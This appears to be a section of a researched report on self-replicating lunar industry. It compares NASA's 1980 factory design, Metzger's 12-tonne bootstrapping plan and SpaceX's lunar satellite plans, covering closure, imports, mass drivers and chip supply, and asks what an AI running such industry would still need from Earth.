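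The hardest element to obtain sets the ratio of soil processed to factory built, because the same soil can yield all the others. The ratio is 2,984 for the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s. With the team's own list of 18 elements, it falls to 45, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne copy. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, a factory that produced all 84 elements would need 100 to 1,000 years to replicate.

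On all the element lists the team tried, processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gives more than 90% closure, but reaching 100% takes ten to a thousand times as much soil. The team therefore thought it might be more economical to settle for 90–95% and import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of manufacturing with lunar material had arrived at a similar range, 90–96%, but for factories that made products other than copies of themselves.

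These percentages mostly measure the supply of elements, and a factory that has silicon may still be unable to make chips. To make every part, the factory needs machines, which have parts of their own, which may need further machines. If each kind of part requires on average r new kinds, a design that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up with 1,000 / (1 − r). That is 2,000 kinds if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team argued that it must end, since there are only finitely many kinds of machine parts and Earth's industry already makes all of them. This is correct, but Earth's industry weighs far more than 100 tonnes, so the argument doesn't show that a factory of that size could make all its own parts. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

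Electronics are the clearest example. The team estimated that controlling the seed would take about 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes. A laptop holds that much today, but the largest memory chips on sale in 1980 stored 64 kilobits, so the seed would have needed about four million. Making modern chips on the Moon would take much heavier equipment than the three tonnes the team allowed for electronics, since a single lithography machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than the entire seed.

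Information closure matters less, because information weighs nothing. The team considered having people on Earth operate the factory by radio, and a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. An AI running in data centres on Earth could control the factory the same way, at least for work that tolerates a short delay. It would have to keep those data centres and their power supply working until the factory could run without them.

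### Imports after ten doublings

After ten doublings, 1,024 factories would make 102,400 tonnes of equipment per working year. That output would require about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts at 96% closure, or about 10,200 tonnes at 90%. The first copy would have needed only four to ten tonnes.

Making the parts would hardly burden Earth's industry, since 10,200 tonnes is about the weight of 7,000 cars. Delivering them would be harder. Landing a tonne on the Moon requires putting about 9.7 tonnes in low Earth orbit, including the landers, so the imports for each working year would require 40,000 to 99,000 tonnes in orbit. Spread over two calendar years, that is 9 to 22 times SpaceX's recent launch rate. At 100 tonnes per flight, Starship would have to fly four to ten times a week. That would take a large launch industry, though a much smaller one than SpaceX would need to launch the million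 tonnes of satellites a year that Musk talks about.

Ten more doublings would multiply the number of factories and their imports by 1,024. The factories would then need 4 to 10 million tonnes of parts per working year, which would take about 560 to 1,400 Starship flights a day. To keep imports at 10,200 tonnes, the factories would have to raise their closure from 90% to 99.99% over those ten doublings. O'Neill's argument that complex parts are cheap to launch is a good one for a young industry but fails if the industry keeps doubling.

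### Woodcock's objection

Woodcock, an engineer at Boeing, doubted that any such industry could grow this fast. No economy in history had done so. The fastest growth Woodcock knew of was Japan's, at roughly 10% a year, which doubles an economy in just over seven years. Some economists thought Japan could grow even this fast only because it could invest in technology that others had already invented. NASA's factory would double in two years, growing 41% a year, and the industry in O'Neill's favoured plan would double about four times a year.

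Woodcock thought that the productivity of people limits growth. On this view, calculating how long a refinery takes to produce its own mass of refined material is not enough. Woodcock was objecting to O'Neill's plans, but the objection applies equally to NASA's, because the team calculated its doubling time in much the same way.

One reply is that the lunar factory has no human workers. In an ordinary economy, the number of machines can double in a few years but the workforce can't, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less to output. If robots do all the work, the workforce doubles along with the machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described an early step towards this, a Japanese plant where FANUC planned to have robots make robots. FANUC expected that within five years the plant would need 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number for its output.

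The reply addresses labour, and history is a poor guide to an economy that needs no workers. But two hundred people would still be needed. Woodcock also argued that a self-growing industry earns nothing until a great many new technologies all work reliably, so he expected severe delays, cost overruns or outright failure. Automation alone does not solve this problem. He preferred to treat industry in space as a sector of the economy on Earth. Single sectors sometimes grow very quickly because they draw money and equipment from all the others. His plan would make the supply claim true, since industry in space would be built up with money and equipment from Earth.

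### What engineers have built since

The NASA team proposed to develop the factory in four phases. In the first, a robot arm would assemble a working copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would also make useful products. In the third, it would have to start with only metal bars, sheets and other industrial stock, and in the fourth, with only minerals and soil.

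Engineers have achieved roughly the first phase. Small modular robots have assembled copies of themselves from modules that people supplied. RepRap 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but people have to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Nobody has built a machine that completes the third or fourth phase.

Researchers have made more progress on some of the components. The Space Studies Institute, which O'Neill founded, built a series of prototype mass drivers. The best reached an acceleration 1,800 times that of Earth's gravity. Maryniak reports that this would shorten a lunar launcher from about five miles to 500 feet. Researchers working for the institute also tested separating lunar minerals with hydrofluoric acid on a laboratory bench, and found that the process would lose chemicals equal to less than 0.1% of the mass processed. In 1996 the institute's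 board approved a project on self-replicating systems, but by 2003 it had found no research proposal that met its funding criteria.

*Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, still treats near-total closure as the most critical problem. It starts from a much more modest machine, a 72-kilogram package for extracting water ice and oxygen from lunar soil. In 2018, NASA cancelled the mission that would have carried this package. Other engineers have proposed starting with as little as 12 tonnes of simpler machines and raising their closure step by step.

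### What the design would require of Earth

If the team's assumptions hold, the first seed must come from Earth, but this would have little effect on Earth because existing factories and rockets could supply the 100 tonnes. Whether the lunar industry would need further supplies depends on closure, the share of its own needs that it can meet. It would rely on Earth's chip plants, workshops and launch sites for decades with the imports that the team recommended, but would need nothing more after the seed if closure were complete.

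The design is evidence against the expansion claim, at least for the first ten doublings of the lunar industry. Earth would need many more rockets, but it would not come close to being covered with factories. The claim becomes plausible again only if the lunar industry keeps doubling for another 20 years and still cannot make the parts it lacks.

But a factory that could copy itself from lunar soil could probably do so more easily on Earth, which has air, water, richer ores and nearby suppliers. The NASA team expected to do much of the development on Earth and listed higher industrial productivity here among the benefits. An AI with such a factory would not have to expand on Earth before going to the Moon, but it would already have the machines to expand here.

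## Metzger's plan to grow lunar industry from 12 tonnes

The NASA team's 100-tonne factory had to be able to copy itself as soon as robots had unpacked it. Three decades later Philip Metzger, a physicist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and three colleagues proposed landing a much smaller set of machines that could not copy itself. These machines would build cruder ones from lunar soil, those would build better ones, and after several generations the industry would make everything it needed. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) estimates that landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years could be enough.

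To keep imports from doubling along with the industry, Metzger and colleagues want to raise closure step by step while the industry is still small. They compare the first machines built on the Moon to those of the 1700s, and expect the industry to reach modern technology within a few decades. That progress took much longer on Earth, but the lunar industry would not have to reinvent anything, and Earth would send it robots and electronics in the meantime.

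### From imported machines to local chips

The plan has seven steps, numbered 1.0 to 6.0 with an extra step at 2.5. The years below assume two years per step, as in the paper's main calculations.

| Generation | Year | What its machines can make | Electronics | Who controls the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines | People on Earth |
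| 2.0 | 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Complete units from Earth | People on Earth |
| 2.5 | 4 | Also plastics, rubbers and some chemicals | Simple components made locally, the rest from Earth | People on Earth |
| 3.0 | 6 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips from Earth | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | 8 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95% local | Mostly the robots, under close supervision |
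| 5.0 | 10 | Chips and whole robots | 99% local | The robots, under loose supervision |
| 6.0 | 12 | Everything the industry needs | 100% local | The robots, almost alone |

Generation 1.0 is modern equipment from Earth. Generation 2.0 is worse because the first refinery can produce only what Metzger and colleagues call "mongrel alloys", poor mixtures of the metals in the soil, so parts must be thick to be strong enough. They assume that machines in generations 2.0 and 2.5 weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals. This "crudeness factor" falls to 1.5 in generation 3.0 and to 1 from generation 4.0 onwards.

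Generation 2.5 works alongside 2.0 because the industry needs new materials quickly. Ice near the Moon's poles contains the carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen needed for plastics and rubbers. In all the other steps, the old machines go out of service when the new ones are ready, except for solar cells and robots, which stay in use.

From generation 3.0 the industry makes the bodies of its robots, while Earth still sends their cameras, computers, motors and sensors. This generation also builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which generation 4.0 uses to build dust-free laboratories. There, robots build the first lithography machines, using chips from Earth. By generation 5.0 the industry makes all its chips on the Moon. They have fewer transistors than chips from Earth, so the industry has to design its machines to work with them.

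### One generation, worked through

The first landing delivers 7.7 tonnes:

| Equipment | Number | Total mass (kg) | Of which electronics (kg) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 1 | 2,000 | – | – |
| Excavators | 5 | 445 | 95 | 1.5 |
| Chemical plants | 2 | 1,526 | 60 | 11.2 |
| Metals refinery | 1 | 1,038 | 19 | 10.0 |
| Solar cell maker | 1 | 188 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3D printers | 8 | 2,028 | 152 | 40.0 |
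| Humanoid robots | 3 | 450 | 45 | 1.2 |
| Total | 21 | 7,675 | 390 | 64.4 |

Each hour, the refinery turns 20 kilograms of soil into 3.15 kilograms of metal, and one of the chemical plants makes a kilogram of plastics and rubber. The eight printers can each print half a kilogram an hour, so they limit output to 4 kilograms of parts an hour, slightly less than the material supplied.

On a few ridges near the poles the Sun shines most of the time, and Metzger and colleagues assume that machines there can run 70% of the time. In two years this gives about 12,300 working hours and 49 tonnes of parts. (The paper puts a generation's maximum production at about 6 tonnes, which is roughly what one printer would make.)

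The set weighs 4.9 tonnes without the power station, the robots and the electronics. A copy in crude alloy weighs 2.5 times as much, or 12.2 tonnes, so 49 tonnes of parts are enough for four copies, or just under three if the industry had to copy the power station too. Four copies also need about 1.4 tonnes of electronics from Earth. The four copies contain 68 machines, which three robots working without a break could assemble in 91 weeks, assuming each machine takes four weeks of robot work.

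The four new sets then replace the old one, so production capacity quadruples in two years, a doubling time of one year. NASA's 1980 factory would also copy itself in one year of work, though the team counted that as two calendar years.

### Why the answer is 12 tonnes or 41

Metzger and colleagues calculated the growth at two speeds. At full speed, every generation makes as many machines as it can, and the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes, with as many as 100,000 humanoid robots, using 41 tonnes delivered from Earth. At half speed, the machines pause to leave time for experiments and slow assembly. The industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics, and generation 6.0 weighs 156 tonnes and has 60 robots. This plan needs only 12 tonnes from Earth, including the 7.7 tonnes of the first landing.

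The faster industry ends up 256 times as large, or eight doublings ahead, and the paper therefore puts the slower one eight years behind. At full speed, Generation 6.0 arrives in year 12, so the slower industry would reach the same size around year 20.

Growing early means shipping more from Earth, because each new machine needs electronics that lunar industry cannot yet make. If electronics kept their 5% share of the starting set, an industry of 40,000 tonnes would contain 2,000 tonnes of them, almost 50 times the total mass that the faster plan lands. Waiting until most electronics are made on the Moon avoids shipping nearly all of this. An AI that wanted to grow the industry sooner could instead send 29 more tonnes and save eight years.

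Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates in *Import AI 480* (Clark, 2026) that landing 12 to 41 tonnes on the Moon with Starship would cost $1.5–4.2 billion at list prices. That is probably a low price for starting a lunar industry. Landing 41 tonnes requires about 400 tonnes in low Earth orbit, counting the landers, and SpaceX launches that much in nine weeks.

The growth depends heavily on how fast the machines can reproduce. Away from the poles, they would run 40% of the time instead of 70%, so each generation would make 57% as much. After six generations, the industry would be about 29 times smaller than at the poles.

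Printing speed matters even more. Metzger and colleagues assumed 0.5 kilograms an hour in their main calculation, but the commercial printers they knew of printed only 0.10 to 0.15. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, the starting set would need ten years to make four crude copies, and six generations would take 60 years instead of 12.

Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the industry has to make the printers too. At that speed, a 300-kilogram printer running 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own mass (the paper says three), or 15 months if it prints in crude alloy. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in aluminium or iron. They expect casting to reach a kilogram an hour.

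How fast the robots work mainly affects how much Earth has to send. If they assembled machines three times as fast, deliveries would fall to about 12 tonnes even without slowing production. If they took three times as long, deliveries would rise to 83 tonnes, because the early generations would need more robots from Earth. Extending the plan by another six to eight years would avoid the extra deliveries.

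### From the Moon to the asteroid belt

Lunar ice is limited, so Metzger and colleagues want to move the centre of the industry to the asteroid belt as soon as possible. In Generation 5.0, 120 tonnes of material is set aside for six spacecraft, which would carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to Ceres, the largest body in the belt. The journey requires a delta-v of 9.5 km/s. With hydrogen and oxygen engines, whose exhaust velocity is about 4.46 km/s, the mass ratio is 8.4 and the fleet needs about 1,400 tonnes of propellant. That is less than 3% of the fluids the lunar industry would have produced.

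Generation 5.0 would use about 10¹⁵ joules of energy a year, a hundred-thousandth of what the United States uses. In the paper, this triples every year, so industry in space overtakes the United States in 11 years and is a million times larger after another 12. If it only doubled every year, overtaking the United States would take 17 years, and growing a millionfold from there would take another 20. If closure really were complete, this growth would need nothing from Earth.

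### What AI could take over

Until then, the plan relies on people on Earth as well as parts from Earth. Operators would control the first robots by radio. To cope with the delay, each operator would work in a simulation of the site, and the robot would copy the operator's actions. Engineers would meanwhile adapt existing technology to lunar materials, vacuum and low gravity.

If each robot always needed its own operator, running one day and night would take about four people working 40-hour weeks. Sixty robots would need 250 operators, which a space agency could afford, but 100,000 would need 420,000. The faster plan therefore relies on robots that need little supervision. The paper uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts, in which robots learn from success and failure by 2030 and reason abstractly by 2050. The lunar industry needs only the first ability. Software has reached abstract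 reasoning earlier than Moravec forecast, as Clark's newsletter also reports that an AI system has proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008.

AI operators and engineers would eliminate labour costs, and might be able to diagnose faults and design each generation far faster. They might also find lighter machines or faster ways to make parts, which would shorten the doubling time. But printing the parts would still take time, and engineers would still have to run a bearing for a long time in similar conditions to learn how it survives two years of lunar dust. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with abundant AI labour but current physical technology, robots on Earth could double in number in about a year. This is close to Metzger's doubling time, though both figures are rough.

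AI would also need chips from Earth until lunar factories could make them. The supply claim is therefore true of this plan for the first decade or two, but Earth's existing factories could make the few tonnes of electronics and robots needed each year without expanding.

### Breakdowns, materials and chips

Metzger and colleagues' equations cover mass, energy, production time and the number of machines. They allow for wear by retiring most machines after each generation, but they do not model either breakdowns that stop production or the spare parts needed to fix them.

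Some of these omissions would matter little. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) uses as a benchmark a starting set with the same 64.36-kilowatt load, and assumes that only 80% of the parts it makes are usable. If that were true of all six generations, the industry would end up about a quarter as large, and a little over two more years of growth would make up the difference.

Wear is more dangerous when machines reproduce slowly. The paper describes growth in terms of three quantities, which give a growth rate of

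g = βu − δ

Here u is the amount of new equipment that each unit of existing equipment makes in a year, β is the share of that new equipment that goes back into growth, and δ is the share of existing equipment that wears out each year. With printers that make 0.5 kilograms an hour, a set of equipment makes two crude copies of itself a year, so u is 2. The industry would still grow quickly if half the machines wore out every year. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, u is 0.4, and the same wear would shrink the industry by a tenth a year even if everything it made went to replacing worn-out machines.

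Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, have simulated breakdowns in a much smaller lunar factory. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes their design, in which a factory that starts with 1.5 tonnes landed on the Moon, including a nuclear reactor, builds simple 15-kilogram robots. In one run, they made motors fail faster and, after day 12, stopped a rover from rescuing broken robots. The factory still had power and had built six robots, but eventually none of them worked.

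Potassium was another weak point, because the robots' batteries need it and the factory extracts only 0.15 kilograms a day. When it was scarce, battery production stalled even though there was plenty of metal. Metzger and colleagues think the Moon has every element a healthy industry needs, but a shortage of one element can still delay production of everything that requires it.

Other work on lunar materials is slightly less confident than theirs. In *Lunar Demandite* (2022), the engineer Alex Ellery concludes that a whole spacecraft could be made from lunar resources, "with certain provisos". In a presentation for NASA, Ellery reduces the materials needed to about ten basic ones and replaces chips with vacuum tubes, but still imports salt from Earth for chemical processing. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds material from asteroids to achieve full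 closure. Filling any of these gaps from Earth would not require much mass at first.

The plan's biggest weakness is that it assumes closure. Metzger and colleagues chose the targets for the share of electronics made locally, from 90% up to 100%. Their model calculates how much Earth must send if the industry meets those targets, but provides no evidence that it can. They expect that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Under SpaceX's plan for lunar factories, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the chips would still be shipped from Earth.

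If the industry missed its targets, Metzger and colleagues would slow its growth to keep the imports affordable. Once the industry reached 40,000 tonnes, importing 1% of its electronics would mean landing 20 tonnes, half the total landed under the faster plan. That is easily affordable once, but after the industry had doubled ten more times, the same share would be 20,000 tonnes.

### Metzger's later revisions

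A later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger 2016), was more cautious about doing without people. Metzger warned that the model "may prove far too simplistic" if hardware failed with nobody there to repair it, and that it was hard to tell how far off the model was. A broken robot might halt work until Earth sent a replacement, which might then fail for the same reason. The revised plan therefore assumes a lunar outpost with astronauts and takes two to four decades. Metzger put the cost of the outpost and industry together at less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

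The growth figures became more optimistic, however. The 2016 paper has 42 tonnes of deliveries growing into as much as 100,000 tonnes, compared with 41 growing into 40,000 in the original. Metzger does not explain the change, but it may come from the original paper's calculations for faster robots, since Tolley (2017), in *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy*, reads a figure approaching 100,000 tonnes off the graph of those calculations. Metzger also claims that growing industry this way reduces the mass to be launched by a factor of more than 20,000, but 100,000 divided by 42 is only about 2,400.

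The model was meant to encourage a larger study, but nobody had funded one by 2016. NASA has since begun to prepare an outpost near the Moon's south pole, where it expects people to work eventually (NASA 2026). But *Lunar Innovation Park*, a paper on NASA's report server that cites Metzger's plan, concludes that no clear and practical path to an economy based on lunar resources has emerged yet.

Money is part of the problem, as Woodcock warned about earlier plans. Metzger's industry could supply an outpost with oxygen, water and spare parts early on, but he concedes that the full investment may not pay off until the industry can sustain itself. Space Settlement Progress' *Lunar-derived propellant fueling a cislunar economy may be competitive with Earth* reports his proposal that governments, citizens' movements or rich individuals should pay for the early stages, before there is a profit.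 It also covers a study in which he found that rocket propellant from lunar ice could compete with propellant from Earth, however cheap launches became, if the mining equipment produced at least 35 times its own mass.

Metzger has since become doubtful about moving most industry off the Earth. In an interview with the University of Central Florida, he said that making goods in space and returning them to Earth did not seem very viable, and that computing and power generation would be better candidates. An AI that wanted computers would have even less need to bring anything back, since it could use them where they were built.

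## SpaceX's plan to build satellites on the Moon with chips from Earth

Metzger and colleagues wanted the lunar industry to make its own chips by its tenth year. SpaceX instead plans for its factories on the Moon to make the heavy parts of AI satellites, while rockets keep delivering the chips from Earth.

The plan appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock-market listing in June. SpaceX expects to "construct most of the mass" of the satellites from lunar raw materials and to "ship chips and other lower mass elements from Earth". A mass driver would then launch the satellites. The passage gives no date, factory mass or target for closure. It lists hurdles, including landing heavy equipment, processing lunar material on a commercial scale and keeping machines working through extreme temperatures, radiation and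 dust.

On 4 August 2026, Musk told investors more about the order of events, according to *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026). Robots would first expand manufacturing on the Moon, which would make it possible to build the mass driver. With "solar and radiator production" there as well, Musk thought SpaceX could reach 1,000 times "the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence launched to space", and perhaps a million times.

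Lunar soil would supply aluminium, titanium and silicon. In *'Pure insanity'* (Gerut, 2026), the head of the lunar rover company Astrolab expects fully robotic factories, launched in pieces and assembled on the surface. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, thinks that Tesla's humanoid robots would do most of the work and that the factories would need nuclear power to get through the 14-day lunar night.

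SpaceX plans to build satellites on the Moon to get past the limits of launching from Earth. At the prospectus's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, a terawatt of satellites weighs 10 million tonnes, the most Musk has suggested Starship could ever launch in a year. SpaceX wants production on the Moon to add terawatts of computing power a year and eventually to support a constellation of about a petawatt, or 1,000 terawatts. According to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*, Musk wrote in February that lunar factories could launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts every year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power".

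Adding a thousand terawatts a year would mean building 10 billion tonnes of satellites annually, about five times the world's yearly steel output. At that rate, with panels like those in SpaceX's first design, it would still take about 700 million years to catch 1% of the Sun's light. Getting there within decades would require satellite production to keep doubling, and the supply of chips would have to double with it.

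### How a mass driver works

A mass driver is a long row of electromagnetic coils. The load sits in a carriage that has its own magnets and floats above the track. Each coil switches on to pull the carriage forward as it approaches, then reverses to push it away once it has passed. At the end of the track, the carriage releases the load, brakes and returns for the next one. Maglev trains use the same kind of motor.

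Throwing a load off the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, or 790 kilowatt-hours per tonne. If the mass driver converts 70% of its electricity into the load's motion, it uses about 1,100 kilowatt-hours per tonne. A tonne of working satellite would generate that much in 11 to 16 hours.

The length of the track depends on the launch speed v, here the Moon's escape velocity of 2.38 km/s, and on the acceleration a:

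L = v²/2a

| Acceleration (multiples of Earth's gravity) | Track length | Time on the track | Peak power for a one-tonne load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 km | 24 seconds | 0.23 GW |
| 100 | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 2.3 GW |
| 1,800 | 160 m | 0.13 seconds | 42 GW |

The last row uses the acceleration of the Space Studies Institute's best prototype. A track that short would suit sacks of ore much better than satellites. SpaceX's first design has 600 square metres of solar panels and a large radiator. At 1,800 times Earth's gravity, each kilogram of it would press on its supports as hard as 1.8 tonnes does on Earth. SpaceX would need a long track or very sturdy satellites, or it could launch the parts packed flat and assemble them in space, which is closer to what O'Neill had in mind.

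The peak power is high because the load is moving fastest just before it leaves, so the driver would have to store energy between launches. The average power would be far lower, at 1.3 gigawatts to launch 10 million tonnes a year, or about a tonne every three seconds. Building the satellites would take much more power, about 170 gigawatts for 10 million tonnes a year if it took 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, as in NASA's 1980 factory. Within three months, though, each satellite would generate as much energy as it took to build.

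Nobody has built an electromagnetic catapult close to what this plan requires. Those on American aircraft carriers deliver about 120 megajoules per launch, and launching one tonne off the Moon takes 23 times as much. *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (cislunarspace.cn, 2026) reports that existing mass drivers can launch only small loads, and lists SpaceX and three smaller companies as developing the technology. The satellites would also need small engines, because a load launched at less than escape velocity comes back around and hits the Moon.

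Building satellites on the Moon would save money mainly by reducing the number of rockets SpaceX has to build and fly. How many fewer it needs depends on how much still has to come from Earth. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Scientific American in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that building there makes sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch, but propellant makes up very little of its price.

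### Why chips are the hard part

Chip makers need silicon with no more than about one foreign atom per billion, and often want it a hundred times purer. They turn crude silicon into a chlorine compound, distil it, and let solid silicon form again from the vapour. Then they grow the silicon into a single crystal and slice it into wafers 30 centimetres across. Apart from silicon and oxygen, a lunar plant would struggle to find most of the materials this process needs. Chlorine is scarce in lunar soil, and a large chip plant on Earth uses tens of millions of litres of ultrapure water a day.

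Printing circuits on the wafers takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the chip, and more than 50 types of specialised equipment, according to Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. A wafer typically spends about three months in the plant.

The most difficult machine is the one that prints the finest patterns, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and almost perfectly smooth mirrors focus the light on the wafer. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from around 5,000 suppliers. Landing one on the Moon would be expensive but possible. Keeping it running without those suppliers would be much harder, since many of them have specialised suppliers too.

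SpaceX is trying to bring more of this work together on Earth at Terafab, a chip plant it plans with Tesla and Intel. Terafab would combine printing mask design, processor and memory production, and packaging design. Its long-term goal is a terawatt of computing hardware a year. But SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its hardware from other companies, and it had not agreed on any specific Terafab projects with Tesla when it filed the prospectus. Electrek (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that it may not achieve its objectives "within the expected timeframes, or at all".

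Launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take more silicon wafers than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, can process. According to the transcript of the August call, published by SpaceX (2026), each satellite will be essentially an optimised version of an Nvidia computer with 72 AI chips. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, a terawatt takes 8.3 million satellites and 600 million chips. Each chip combines two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres, so a wafer yields around 30 chips before the plant discards the faulty ones. The chips would therefore need 20 million wafers a year, not counting memory. TSMC can process about 17 million wafers a year of all kinds.

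### How little the chips weigh

The silicon weighs very little by comparison. A piece that size weighs about 1.5 grams. With its memory, each AI chip contains roughly 4.5 grams of silicon, so a 1.2-tonne satellite needs only about a third of a kilogram. All the silicon for a terawatt of computing would weigh 2,700 tonnes, slightly more than SpaceX now launches in a year.

To become a computer, bare silicon also needs packaging, circuit boards, power supplies and connectors, and the result depends heavily on whether these are made on the Moon or on Earth. The table compares the options for a terawatt of satellites a year. It assumes that a packaged chip weighs 200 grams, that a chip with its share of the boards and power supplies weighs 2 kilograms, and that landing a tonne on the Moon takes 9.7 tonnes in low Earth orbit, as calculated for NASA's factory.

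| What comes from Earth | Mass per satellite | Share of the satellite | Total per year (tonnes) | Starship flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 0.3 kg | 0.03% | 2,700 | 0.7 |
| Packaged chips | 14 kg | 1.2% | 120,000 | 32 |
| Chips with boards and power supplies | 144 kg | 12% | 1,200,000 | 319 |
| The whole satellite, launched to low Earth orbit | 1,200 kg | 100% | 10,000,000 | 274 |

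One tonne of packaged chips from Earth is enough for about 83 tonnes of satellites, and SpaceX would need less than an eighth as many flights as it would to launch the satellites whole. If the boards come from Earth too, the advantage disappears. Landing on the Moon takes so much propellant that building satellites there saves flights to low Earth orbit only if less than about 10% of each satellite comes from Earth. For satellites bound for deep space, launching from Earth also takes more flights, so the limit rises to between a quarter and a half.

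Today's hardware is much too heavy for this. An Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, more than the entire satellite in this calculation. Most of that weight is frame, copper and cooling equipment, which a lunar factory might be able to make. Musk expects the satellite version to be a "radical simplification" of the rack. But a factory that received only packaged chips would still need a demanding electronics industry to mount them on circuit boards in a very clean room, test them and discard the failures. The factory's robots and machines would need chips too.

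### What engineers have made from simulated soil

Researchers have very little lunar soil, so they practise on simulants, which are powders of terrestrial rock with a similar composition. The most relevant work comes from Blue Origin, which announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells and power cables from simulants. Its process melts the powder at more than 1,600 °C and passes a current through it. Oxygen bubbles off, and iron, silicon and aluminium separate out. Blue Origin reported making silicon more than 99.999% pure, and glass covers to protect the cells, but did not give the cells' efficiency. Silicon that is 99.999% pure has ten foreign atoms per million, which may be good enough for a solar cell but is about 10,000 times too impure for chips.

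A team led by the University of Potsdam took a simpler route in 2025. It melted simulant into glass and coated it with perovskite, a material that works in solar cells even with many defects. The cells converted about 10% of the light into electricity, against roughly 18% for the panels on SpaceX's first design, and the team thought clearer glass could raise the cells' efficiency to 23%. The perovskite would come from Earth, but a kilogram would cover about 400 square metres, so local material would make up about 99% of the panel's mass. SpaceX likewise wants to combine local material with parts from Earth in its satellites.

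Researchers at the University of Glasgow and the European Space Agency have extracted metal from simulated lunar soil. They put the soil in molten calcium chloride at 950 °C and passed a current through it for 50 hours, which removed 96% of the oxygen and left a powder of mixed alloys. A factory would still have to separate the alloys and recover the salt. Alex Ellery, who favours this process for a self-replicating lunar factory, has 3D-printed parts of an electric motor, using plastic filled with iron powder for the magnetic core. This shows that a printer can make the shapes, but the materials were bought on Earth, so it doesn't show whether lunar soil can supply them.

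All of this took place in laboratories, with people and a full range of equipment on hand. Aluminium structures, glass and modest solar cells look achievable, and they make up much of a satellite's mass. Nobody has yet linked the steps into a production line that turns simulated soil into satellite bodies, let alone run one in a vacuum.

### What is due to land on the Moon

NASA's plans for the next few years are much smaller than Musk's. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes three phases for NASA's base near the Moon's south pole. Until 2029, robots will look for good sites. Between 2029 and 2032, NASA plans to build up power, communications and cargo transport. It will concentrate on making the base habitable for astronauts only after 2032.

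On 7 November 2026 NASA selected eight companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon over the next decade. Jack Clark's estimate of Starship's list prices implies $100–125 million per tonne landed. At those prices, the full $10 billion would deliver 80 to 100 tonnes, about the mass of the seed that NASA's team designed in 1980. The packaged chips alone for a terawatt of satellites would weigh more than 1,000 times as much every year.

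NASA also awarded $1.3 billion to Blue Origin and two other companies for separate tasks, such as testing communications, moving cargo and surveying the surface with drones. Other awards cover power generation and wireless power transfer. A factory would need all of these, so the base could save SpaceX some early work. However, none of the phases Osmonbekov describes includes industrial-scale manufacturing.

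SpaceX has not yet landed anything on the Moon. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s AI pivot promises the stars. Could it cost NASA the moon?* reports that NASA chose the company in 2020 to develop a lander for astronauts, with the landing then planned for 2024, and reopened the contract to competitors in late 2025. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, now wants "boots on the moon" in 2028, according to Fortune (2026). The company must first learn to refuel Starship in orbit. A former SpaceX engineer told Gerut that Musk's timelines are "usually off by a few years".

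### Whether the chips must keep coming

If the plan worked as described and the deliveries from Earth then stopped, the lunar factories could keep making metal, glass and solar panels until their own electronics wore out, but they could not finish any new AI satellites. An AI that relied on these factories would have to keep the chip plants on Earth running, along with their suppliers, their power stations and the launch sites.

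At a terawatt a year, those plants would have to process more wafers than TSMC can today. That would be a large expansion of one industry, but it would take up little of the Earth's surface. At Musk's 1,000 terawatts a year, they would need about 1,200 times TSMC's capacity. TSMC uses roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so equally efficient plants would use 30,000 terawatt-hours, about as much as the whole world uses now. At that scale, industry on Earth would have to expand greatly even if the heavy manufacturing moved to the Moon.

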